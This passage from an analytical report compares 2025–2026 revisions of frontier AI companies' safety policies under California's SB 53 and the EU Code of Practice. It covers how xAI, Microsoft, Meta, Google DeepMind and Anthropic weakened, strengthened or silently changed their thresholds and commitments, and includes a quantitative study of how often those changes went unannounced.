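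These additions could make the June policy safer overall, especially if xAI takes the condition on development seriously. However, they do not replace the missing limits, because none of them gives outsiders a result to check.

### Why the numbers disappeared

xAI kept the numerical MASK limit in its December policy, although it knew that it had missed the limit four months earlier and that SB 53 was about to make it answerable for the policy. This is evidence against the simplest form of the liability argument. The clause on benefits may have made keeping the limit feel safe, or the company may not have thought much about enforcement until later.

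The EU Code requires measurable risk tiers, so its wording cannot explain the deletion either. If xAI had mapped its policy to the Code faithfully, its thresholds would have become more definite. OpenAI wrote for the same Code and published tiers for most of its risks.

The way xAI used the Code is a better explanation. The Code asks for tiers based on what a model can do, and neither of xAI's limits, a refusal rate and a lying rate, was of that kind. A drafter working through the Code's headings could reasonably have decided that they did not belong under "risk tiers". Removing them would have been a correction only if xAI had written new tiers in their place. If the drafter instead replaced them with another company's general sentences, the result would have been very like the June policy.

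Other causes are plausible. xAI had dropped thresholds before any law required it to follow its policy. The February 2025 draft gave example limits for scores on hacking tests, and Grok 4 scored well above those limits by August, when the new policy omitted them. The company's business was also changing by the summer of 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that Grok 4.5, pitched mainly as a tool for coding and other agentic work, was the company's first release since it went public. Shareholders can sue a public company over misleading statements, so its lawyers may have wanted fewer precise promises for reasons unrelated to AI law.

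Grok 4.20 had easily met the MASK limit, so fear of missing it again seems a weak motive for dropping it, unless xAI expected its new coding models to score as badly as Grok Code Fast 1.

xAI has not explained the change. Zhu, who codes the loss of the MASK limit as a weakening, found no changelog or announcement for any of xAI's revisions. This could itself break SB 53's rule on justifying material changes. Removing every numerical limit from a policy looks material, though California would have to prove it.

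xAI's June policy may be only a summary of the full framework it gave the AI Office, so the missing tiers may be in the full version. If they are, xAI now shows only the regulator the numerical limits it used to publish.

Even then, the Office would judge xAI by xAI's own definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies should have to disclose such choices, including what they count as a conclusive test. Under this proposal, xAI would still make these choices itself but would have to publish the criteria it now only mentions.

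## Mixed results at Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind each keep a single safety policy, as xAI does, and all three revised it in early 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. Microsoft replaced one of its own rules with a weaker legal minimum, but the law also led it to cover more risks. Meta changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold, with no visible link to any law. Google DeepMind strengthened more of its policy than it weakened, and cited no legal duty for any of the changes.

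The new texts are Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Microsoft's framework shares its name with OpenAI's compliance document. The counts in the last row come from Zhu, who traced each commitment from the old text to the new one. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere.

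| | Microsoft, February 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation | Adds loss of control | Gives loss of control a working threshold |
| Thresholds | Same wording for the older risks, none for the new ones | Wider definition of a Critical model, new numerical tests | Adds a lower threshold for weapons |
| Consequences | Keeps the promise to pause | Replaces two bans with conditions | Raises security, narrows the rule on repeat assessments |
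| Review of the policy | At least every 12 months, previously every six | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Weakened / strengthened / added | 9 / 4 / 8 | 11 / 13 / 57 | 6 / 10 / 11 |

### A legal minimum in place of a stricter rule

In its February 2025 policy, Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how the policy might need to improve. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft explains the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

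No law required Microsoft to review less often, since the EU Code and the state laws set yearly review as a minimum. Microsoft lowered its own commitment to match that minimum and cited the law as its reason, which is unusually direct evidence for the hypothesis.

The loss is small because the six-monthly discussions were a review, not a risk threshold. Microsoft also published no new version between February 2025 and February 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discussions ever changed anything. Microsoft made a related promise firmer. It had said it would publish updates as it adopted them "where appropriate", and it now promises to publish every material revision within 30 days, California's deadline.

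Microsoft's initial screening uses general benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, to pick out models that need closer testing for dangerous abilities. In 2025 it covered any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model whose initial training used more than 10²⁶ operations. It now covers any model that falls under frontier rules in "applicable laws", such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

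| Invented model | 2025 screening | 2026 screening |
|---|---|---|
| Offered in Europe, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, unremarkable abilities expected | No | Yes, because the AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ |
| Trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations by a new method, expected to be the world's best at coding | Yes | No, unless the AI Office brings it under the Act |

The new rule covers more large models and fewer small, efficient ones. In 2025, Microsoft had described the link between computing power and performance as imperfect. The new rule also covers models that Microsoft trained further using more than a third of the original computing power, whether Microsoft or another company built them. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use the same fraction.

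When Microsoft replaced the old sentence with the reference to applicable laws, it also removed a footnote that defined "frontier capabilities" as performance significantly better than the existing best in one general ability, or better than the existing best in most of them. The policy still uses the term, now undefined, to decide which screened models must undergo the deeper tests for dangerous abilities.

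Readers of the 2025 text could judge whether a model was due for the deeper tests by comparing its benchmark scores with those of its rivals, but the 2026 text gives them nothing to compare the scores with. Microsoft probably did not intend this, and the old definition would have missed a dangerous model that only equalled its rivals. Still, the threshold clearly lost content because Microsoft replaced its own wording with a legal category.

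Microsoft weakened its testing schedule more seriously. It used to promise to repeat the deeper assessment of a model at least every six months, but now promises to do so only after a material change in the released model's risk, for example from extensive further training. The changelog attributes this to "emerging industry standards" rather than to the law.

The change would matter if, for example, hackers found a way of prompting an unchanged model that made it much better at attacking power grids. The 2025 policy would have required a deeper assessment within six months, but under the 2026 policy Microsoft would first have to decide that the discovery was a material change. Although the general benchmarks still run every six months, they might not detect an improvement in one specialised skill.

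### Risks that the law brought in

Microsoft's 2025 policy tracked three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that can complete expert work on their own. The 2026 changelog lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the updates that followed the EU Code and the two state laws. Microsoft very probably added manipulation because of the Code, since neither state law lists it.

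Neither of the new risks has a threshold. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for them and how to set criteria for accepting them. But the policy requires Microsoft to rate a model as low, medium, high or critical on every tracked capability, using the thresholds in an appendix. If a model talked a third of volunteers into revealing their bank passwords, Microsoft could not use the appendix to decide whether that was a medium or a high risk.

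Microsoft's initial screening is also poorly suited to finding a highly manipulative model. It tests six general abilities, including mathematics but not persuasion, and a model could become much more manipulative without getting better at mathematics. Microsoft intends to screen for the tracked dangers more directly as tests improve.

The law therefore led Microsoft to add manipulation to its list, but Microsoft has not yet published the measurable tier that the EU Code requires. It may have written one for the AI Office. Meta, which has not signed the Code, added loss of control in April but not manipulation. Google DeepMind had included a manipulation threshold in September 2025.

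Microsoft's revision kept the thresholds for its three older risks word for word, so they are no more measurable than before. A model still poses a high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds like this one are more flexible while the science of testing is still developing.

Microsoft also retained its promise to pause when it aligned its policy with SB 53. If it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will stop developing and deploying the model until safeguards can address the risk. This promise is broader than the specific duty to halt that OpenAI left out of its compliance document. It covers any risk Microsoft identifies under the policy, so it could even apply to manipulation.

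This counts against the idea that lawyers reliably delete whatever the law does not require. But the promise may have felt safe to keep because its wording lets Microsoft decide which risks it cannot mitigate.

### Meta's new consequences

Meta rates each model's risk before it adds safeguards. In 2025 its policy prescribed "Stop" for a Critical rating and "Do not release" for a High rating. Version 2 replaces these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

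Meta discloses both changes in its changelog and doesn't attribute either to a law. A legal requirement is very unlikely to explain them, because the old bans were at least as strict as anything in SB 53 or the EU Code.

The change to the High rating is smaller than it appears from the labels. Under the old text, which Zhu quotes, Meta already had to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", so it seems a release was allowed once the safeguards worked. The new text makes this explicit and requires Meta to define, implement and validate the safeguards first. Outsiders could previously point to a flat ban, but now they would have to argue about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

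The change to the Critical rating goes further, but Meta also widened the definition of a Critical model. It had relied on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack or other catastrophic scenario. A model can now also be Critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one. The two changes work in opposite directions:

| Invented model in training | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
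|---|---|---|
| If stolen, it would greatly help attackers, but rival models would help them too | Not Critical, because its help is not unique | Critical, so development needs safeguards |
| It alone would make an attack possible, and no safeguard works yet | Stop | Wait for safeguards that reduce the risk, then continue |

In the second case, the immediate result could be the same under both versions, because Meta has to hold the model until a safeguard works. The new policy is looser about what happens next. It is also inconsistent about how far the safeguards must reduce risk. The table of thresholds allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the explanation below it requires a reduction to moderate or lower.

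Meta added numerical tests that make parts of the policy easier to check:

- **Cyberattacks:** Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta treats it as High and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. A model with only a 13% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would reach that level.
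- **Biological weapons:** A model rated above moderate must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards.
- **Deception:** Once a model has certain abilities, such as completing two-hour software tasks, it must score at least 40% on MASK, the test of lying under pressure that xAI dropped from its own policy in June.

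The second and third limits are loose. A model that complied with 60% of the disguised requests about biological weapons could pass. Meta calls both sets of figures illustrative and says they may change. But it promises to publish its test results, so outsiders could compare them with the limits, as they once could at xAI.

Meta's blog post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls version 2 "more rigorous". This fairly describes the tests, but not the response to a Critical rating.

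Meta's way of releasing models may explain the new consequences better than the law does. Version 2 distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from use by Meta's own staff to publishing the weights. Meta can keep filters and monitoring on a model that it runs itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. A flat ban on release therefore suits models with published weights better than models that Meta runs itself.

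Meta had also loosened the policy before either SB 53 or the final EU Code existed. In March 2025 it replaced the published file without changing the version number. Zhu found that the edited policy no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones. Version 2 covers some of these again, including models as advanced as one that Meta has already found could contribute to a catastrophe.

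### What Google DeepMind strengthened and weakened

Google DeepMind bases its policy on Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The table compares version 3.1 of the policy with version 3.0, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Threshold for severe harm | Adds a threshold for significant harm | Stronger |
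| Models that could undermine human control | Exploratory thresholds, with no rule for accepting the risk | A threshold with such a rule | Stronger |
| Conditions for accepting a risk | Introduced with "for example" | Stated without that phrase | Stronger |
| Safeguards on models used inside Google for AI research | Required for large-scale use | Required for high-risk use | Mixed |
| New assessment of an updated model | After a material increase in performance | Only if Google DeepMind also believes the increase could undermine its case for accepting the risk | Weaker |
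| Response to an early warning | May add further assessments | May move the warning level | Weaker |

The new weapons threshold could cover smaller disasters that OpenAI's compliance document may miss. A model that could help a small group kill 60 people might now meet the threshold, even if it could not help anyone kill thousands. But Google DeepMind gives no figure separating significant harm from severe harm.

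Version 3.0 gave its conditions for accepting a risk only as examples, so Google DeepMind could have accepted a risk for a reason the policy did not mention. Version 3.1 removes "for example" and lists the conditions, although one of them still allows the company to decide that its existing security is "adequate".

The same exception weakens the new security standard. Version 3.1 introduces "Security Level 2+" for models that cross the weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds. This level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. The policy only recommends the level and lets Google DeepMind accept a lower one, although *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes it as a commitment to a higher standard.

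Of the weaker provisions, the rule on updated models could have the largest effect. Suppose an update makes a model 20% better at writing software. Version 3.0 called for a new risk assessment if the improvement was material. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment if it does not believe the improvement undermines its earlier conclusion. It may run a few quick tests before deciding, but it would need the full assessment to find out whether it was right.

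The early warnings have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind sets them slightly below its critical thresholds to give itself time to prepare. If a model reaches a warning level but the company judges that the model is still far from the threshold, it may now move the warning level. This could be sensible if the warning came too early, but the policy does not publish the warning levels, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had moved one for that reason or for its own convenience.

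The changelog covers both changes only with a line about "more detail on our risk management process".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's policy has no equivalent of Microsoft's pause. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before release, but it says that this condition on safeguards does not apply to "further development", where only the condition on security applies. The EU Code, which Google has signed, also covers development.

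### Legal wording without a citation

Google DeepMind's policy cites no legal duty. Its closest reference to one is a footnote on other companies' policies that links to Anthropic's page on SB 53. But some of the policy's changes match the law closely. For example, Security Level 2+ is aimed at the same groups of attackers as the EU Code's minimum.

Google DeepMind will review its policy early if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the policy's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Meta's version 2 has almost the same clause, and both follow the Code's wording, although Meta declined to sign the Code. Meta also promises a channel for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that appears in SB 53's whistleblower protections.

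The lack of a citation therefore does not prove that the law had no influence. This matters most for Google DeepMind's rule on updated models. Version 3.0 explained that a material improvement calls for a new assessment because it may undermine the justification for accepting the model's risk. In version 3.1, that explanation became a second condition. The EU Code has nearly the same test for when a company must update its report on a model.

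If Google DeepMind took the condition from the Code, a legal minimum replaced a stricter company rule, as it did at Microsoft. The consequences would be more serious here because this rule determines whether a model is tested. But version 3.0 had already combined the Code's language with the broader trigger, so the borrowed wording alone cannot explain why the company narrowed the trigger.

The evidence that legal requirements influenced the consequences in Meta's policy is weaker. Meta's new condition for developing a Critical model, that risks be "within acceptable levels", resembles the Code's rule on when a company may proceed. But almost any conditional rule would use similar words, and the Code did not require Meta to give up a ban.

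Google DeepMind and Meta write under the same laws, but Meta defines one shared threshold more precisely. Both companies watch for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind gave a twofold increase as an example until September 2025, and version 3.1 did not restore it. Meta added a test that requires its model, in several fields such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, to reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, and to do so on at least two benchmarks per field within 18 months.

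## What counting every revision shows

The comparisons so far focus on changes that someone considered important, so they could miss many smaller changes in the other direction. Zhu reduced this problem by tracing every commitment through twelve revisions, including the latest ones at xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind. The results confirm that companies weaken existing commitments far more often than they strengthen them, but they don't show that this became more common once the laws applied.

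### How Zhu counted the changes

Twelve developers published safety policies after the Seoul summit, and Zhu looked for every public version of each. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never issued a second numbered or dated version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven developers had made 19 revisions in total. Zhu traced twelve of these and left out seven. Six of the seven left out were Anthropic's, and Anthropic had published five of those six with every edit marked.

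A commitment here is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. Zhu compared each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Commitments that appeared only in the new version counted as additions. This produced 710 entries. As before, figures for "weakened" include removals and relocations.

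Two of the coding rules affect the totals. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. For example, Meta's rule on High-rated models counted as weakened because Meta dropped the flat ban on release, even though it added a duty to validate the safeguards. Zhu also treated items listed after "including" as part of the promise, so dropping one was a material change, while dropping an item introduced by "for example" was not.

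Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted the changes into three groups:

- **Announced:** someone who read only the account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it.
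- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all.

Microsoft's note about "adjusting" how often it updates its policy is a partial announcement because it doesn't show that Microsoft halved the frequency of its promised reviews.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has a strict form, which counts partial announcements as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

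> Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision contained 21 material changes. The company announced 3 of them in its changelog, partially announced 5 and did not mention 13. The rate of unannounced changes is 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, under the strict count, which includes the partial announcements, and 13 ÷ 21, or 62%, under the lenient count, which leaves them out.

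### What companies told their readers

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. xAI made the other four and explained none of them. The eight accounts cover 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%.

These rates depend on what counts as one change. A changelog usually describes changes by theme, so counting three related edits separately produces more silent changes than counting them together. Zhu also counted by policy section, treating a section as announced if the company had identified any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

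Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic's 14,274-word account of its February 2026 rewrite clearly identified 28 of 86 material changes, while Google DeepMind's 358-word changelog for version 3.1 identified 14 of 27. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Companies were also less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. The table breaks down the 392 changes, using Zhu's counts.

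| Type of change | Number | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Almost all of that gap comes from partial announcements, which mention a change without making clear whether it weakens or strengthens the policy. Companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings. For version 3.1, Google DeepMind clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

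Zhu discusses two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The people who write a changelog may record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest, which would hide strengthenings and weakenings equally. Or a company may advertise what outsiders want to see and say less about what it has loosened. Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits the second explanation better, but does not infer intent. Similar shares of weakenings and strengthenings went completely unmentioned, which suggests that accidental omission also played a large part.

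### Whether commitments weakened faster after SB 53

Across all twelve revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and companies weakened 230 of them, or 75%. To test whether SB 53 made this worse, Zhu compared revisions published before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 with later ones. The share of changed commitments that were weakened fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

That share leaves out additions, and it also leaves out commitments that stayed the same. The last two rows of the table bring them in, using Zhu's figures for each revision. (Those figures add up to 307 changed commitments, not 306, which makes no difference to the percentages.)

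| | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 6 | 6 |
| Commitments in the old versions | 274 | 262 |
| Weakened | 113 | 117 |
| Strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Added | 52 | 121 |
| Weakened, as a share of existing commitments that changed | 78% | 72% |
| Weakened, as a share of all material changes, including additions | 57% | 41% |
| Weakened, as a share of all existing commitments | 41% | 45% |

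Weakening became a little less common, much less common or slightly more common, depending on the measure. The large fall, from 57% to 41%, happened because additions more than doubled while the number of weakened commitments barely changed. Meta made 57 of the 121 later additions. Without Meta's revision, the 41% becomes 52%, and the 72% becomes 77%, almost the same as before the law.

The last row is the best measure of loss because it shows how likely an existing commitment was to survive a revision intact, but it is sensitive to a single document. The earlier figure, 41%, includes a revision that xAI made to its draft policy after ten days, which changed one of 42 commitments. Without that revision, the figure is 48%, and the apparent increase after SB 53 becomes a small decrease.

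The counts therefore give no good evidence that companies weakened their commitments faster once SB 53 applied, or that the law made commitments much harder to drop.

The date is also a poor dividing line because duties under the EU Code had already begun on 2 August 2025. If we divide the revisions there instead, the share of changed existing commitments that were weakened falls from 87% to 70%. If we also count additions, the share that were weakened falls from 64% to 42%.

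Anthropic's October 2024 revision and OpenAI's April 2025 revision account for 121 of the 122 changes made before the European rules began, so the apparent improvement afterward comes from comparing two companies' documents with everyone else's. The earlier changes do show that companies could weaken their policies heavily before either set of rules applied.

xAI's December 2025 policy creates a similar problem, because it counts as an earlier revision although xAI wrote it for SB 53. Moving it to the later group changes the weakening shares only slightly, to 79% and 71%.

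The counts also leave out the documents that companies wrote most directly for the law, which is a more serious problem for testing the hypothesis. Zhu used Anthropic's compliance document only to check whether missing commitments had moved there. Zhu did not consult OpenAI's, which came out 13 months after the policy revision that Zhu traced. These totals therefore do not include OpenAI's decision to leave its promise to halt out of its compliance document.

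### Why additions don't cancel losses

Suppose a policy has ten commitments, one of which forbids the company from releasing a model that crosses its biology threshold until outside testers have finished. A drafter removes that ban and adds nine commitments on incident reporting, record keeping and yearly reviews. Only one of the ten changes weakens the policy, which now has 18 commitments. But the company can now release a model that crosses the threshold without waiting for the outside testers.

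Something like this may be happening in the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these policies sometimes lacked "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

Additions can still make a policy better. Meta's changes in 2026 included numerical tests that let outsiders check things they could not check before. In a simple count, such a test and a new paragraph on staff training are one addition each.

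Sorting the changes by subject would help. Zhu assigned every commitment to one of nine categories:

| Category | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 86 | 78% | 36% |
| Triggers and thresholds | 69 | 60% | 18% |
| Safeguards not tied to a test result | 69 | 71% | 29% |
| Testing methods | 65 | 72% | 41% |
| Consequences of a test result | 60 | 53% | 28% |
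| Publication of results | 47 | 69% | 29% |
| Security | 34 | 55% | 24% |
| Which risks the company tests for | 30 | 46% | 25% |
| Outside testers and auditors | 20 | 59% | 41% |

Triggers, thresholds and consequences account for 129 of the 480 material changes, or 27%, so most of the changes behind the 75% figure concern other parts of the policies. Companies rarely left a change to a trigger or threshold entirely unmentioned, but in many cases they disclosed only that something about it had changed. Zhu notes that companies repeatedly removed numbers from commitments in this category, as when Google DeepMind dropped its example of a twofold increase in the pace of AI progress.

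Zhu's paper does not report how many changes in each category were weakenings, or how this differed before and after the laws. Anyone could calculate both from the coding sheet Zhu released. If writing policies to satisfy the laws weakened their thresholds, the later weakenings should be concentrated in thresholds and consequences, while the additions should be concentrated in subjects the laws list, such as governance and publication. If the later weakenings were spread across the categories much as before, the legal explanation would look less plausible.

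That split would still be too coarse without another label showing whether any law requires the commitment. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold and its rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk both count as consequences, but the EU Code requires only the release rule. A crosswalk should therefore affect them differently.

### How far to trust the coding

A model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded all 710 entries, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then decided 244 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which produced one correction. Claude models later repeated the coding three times. Zhu reviewed the 249 entries where any of those runs differed from the existing codes, and fresh copies of the model coded the same entries without seeing the earlier answers.

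No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models all used Zhu's rules, and models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be. There is little sign that the model favoured its maker, Anthropic, which was coded as weakening 82% and 93% of the existing commitments it changed in its two traced revisions. Without Anthropic, the overall share of changes coded as weakening would be 67%.

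The codes for the direction of each change are more reliable than the codes for whether the company announced it. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, and Zhu compared their answers with the final codes on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

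The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how entries are classified. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu reviewed the disputed entries, mostly because many silent changes were reclassified as partial announcements. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the overall weakening share from 77% to 75%. Leaving out every commitment that became both stricter and looser reduces the weakening share to 70%, so the rule about mixed changes does not explain the result either.

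The study has no comparison group outside AI. Companies in other industries might weaken their policies as often, or describe the changes just as poorly.

### How definite the policies were to begin with

Zhu measured how policies changed, but a policy can lose a third of its commitments and still be stronger than one that had few to begin with. Stelling and colleagues scored how good all twelve policies were as they stood in 2025, mostly before companies revised them for SB 53.

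The team scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each of their 65 criteria. A policy scored 0% if it did not mention a subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if nothing could reasonably improve it. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. The team weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four broad areas.

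Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the highest-scoring policy on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best of all policies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
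| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but copying would improve their thresholds much less. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, the EU Code requires companies to define measurable tiers when none had done this well, and some vague thresholds may reflect weak science as much as legal caution.

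The detailed results show how little most policies had specified:

- No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, such as less than a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage.
- No company scored above 10% on numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that attempts to get around them must fail at least 99% of the time.
- No company scored above 50% on showing that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk acceptable.
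- Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored as high as 50% on a policy of halting development when safeguards were inadequate.

Two of those four, Anthropic and Meta, loosened their rules on halting in early 2026. The scores do not reflect this because the team assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the earlier version of Meta's. Scoring the new versions on the same criteria would show whether the additions raised the overall standard while some commitments weakened.

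The ranking depends partly on what Stelling and colleagues chose to score. They counted explicit promises and ignored safety research and model reports, so Google DeepMind scored 20%, just below Meta's 21%, although other assessments rate Google DeepMind higher. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped write G42's policy, as the paper discloses.

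Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation in the paper is that companies can publish ambitious promises more easily when they are less likely to have to act on them. This fits the argument about liability, since a promise to halt at a dangerous capability barely constrains a company until it is close to building a model with that capability.

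### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The current rules require less. SB 53 requires only "a justification for that modification" (California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), and the changelog in the European Commission's Code need only describe "how and why" the policy changed.

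A company can satisfy either rule without telling readers which commitments it changed. Suppose a company removes two rules from its policy, one requiring 200 hours of outside testing before a release and one forbidding executives from waiving the result. It could describe the revision in several ways:

| Kind of account | Invented wording | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "Fixed testing periods do not suit every model, so we have adopted a more flexible approach." | Why the company changed something about testing |
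| General changelog | "Updated outside testing and governance provisions." | Which parts of the policy to look at |
| List of changes | "Outside testing: previously 200 hours, now no minimum. Executive waivers: previously forbidden, now allowed." | Both losses |
| Marked-up version | Both old sentences crossed out, with any new text beside them | Both losses, after comparing the wording |

A reader of the justification would not learn that the company had removed its ban on waivers, even if the justification was honest and the company was right that fixed periods are a bad idea.

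So far, SB 53's duty to justify changes has not made companies' accounts clearer. Among the eight revisions with an account, the strict rate was 60% before the law took effect (five revisions) and 67% afterwards (three revisions). These groups are too small for the increase to mean much.

Zhu tested the value of marked-up versions on Anthropic's April 2026 revision, which was small. Of the 61 commitments compared, four had weakened and one was new. The marked-up version showed all five changes, but Anthropic's changelog and version history alone did not clearly identify two of them.

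Zhu argues that a marked-up version would satisfy the proposed duty, but a marked-up version does not show the direction of a change, which the duty is supposed to require. Even with Anthropic's three accounts of the April revision, readers still had to work out the direction of two changes themselves. A marked-up version would also help little with a complete rewrite, since nearly every line would be new. A list of changes is most valuable for such rewrites, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, with 86 material changes, is the largest in the study.

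Companies may not need to list their revisions when both versions of a policy are available, because language models have made it easy to compare them. Zhu points out that the AI Office receives every update from the Code's signatories and could calculate the silent revision rate itself. The public may not have both versions, since SB 53 does not require a company to keep its old policy online, and Anthropic has already withdrawn earlier versions of its compliance document. Requiring companies to keep every version public would be simpler than requiring them to list their revisions, and would solve part of the problem.

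Companies would have reasonable objections to a duty to list changes. Neither SB 53 nor the Code defines a material change, so a company and a regulator could disagree about what belongs on the list. Some changes are also hard to classify. Of those Zhu traced, 54 made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another. Showing the old and new requirements side by side would avoid most arguments about how to classify a change, and giving the reason would help readers recognise a genuine correction.

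The duty could also discourage precise promises. A company that lowered its promised testing from 200 hours to 100 would have to publish the reduction, while one that had promised only "appropriate testing" could make the same cut without publishing anything.

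## Causes of weaker thresholds other than the law

Companies gave reasons unrelated to legal compliance for some of the most important weakenings. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause. OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards in much the same situation. Google DeepMind removed a numerical value from one of its thresholds without explaining why.

At least three explanations compete with legal drafting. Competition makes it expensive to hold a model back. Immature measurement makes a precise threshold hard to apply. And a promise that cost nothing while models were weak becomes a burden as they approach the threshold. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

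| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Commitments most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whenever rivals are close | Weaker | Delays and costly safeguards, with new exceptions for what rivals do |
| Immature measurement | After a company has tried to use its own tests | Either way | Numbers and test methods, but not consequences |
| Models nearing thresholds | Shortly before the company would have to act | Weaker | The next threshold in line, while distant ones stay strict |
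| Legal drafting | Around drafts of laws and legal deadlines | Weaker where the old rule exceeded the law, stronger where it fell short | Promises that no law requires, and subjects that a law lists |

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the commitment was narrower. According to the text that Zhu reprints, if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had that security in place.

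From version 2 on, the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

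- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

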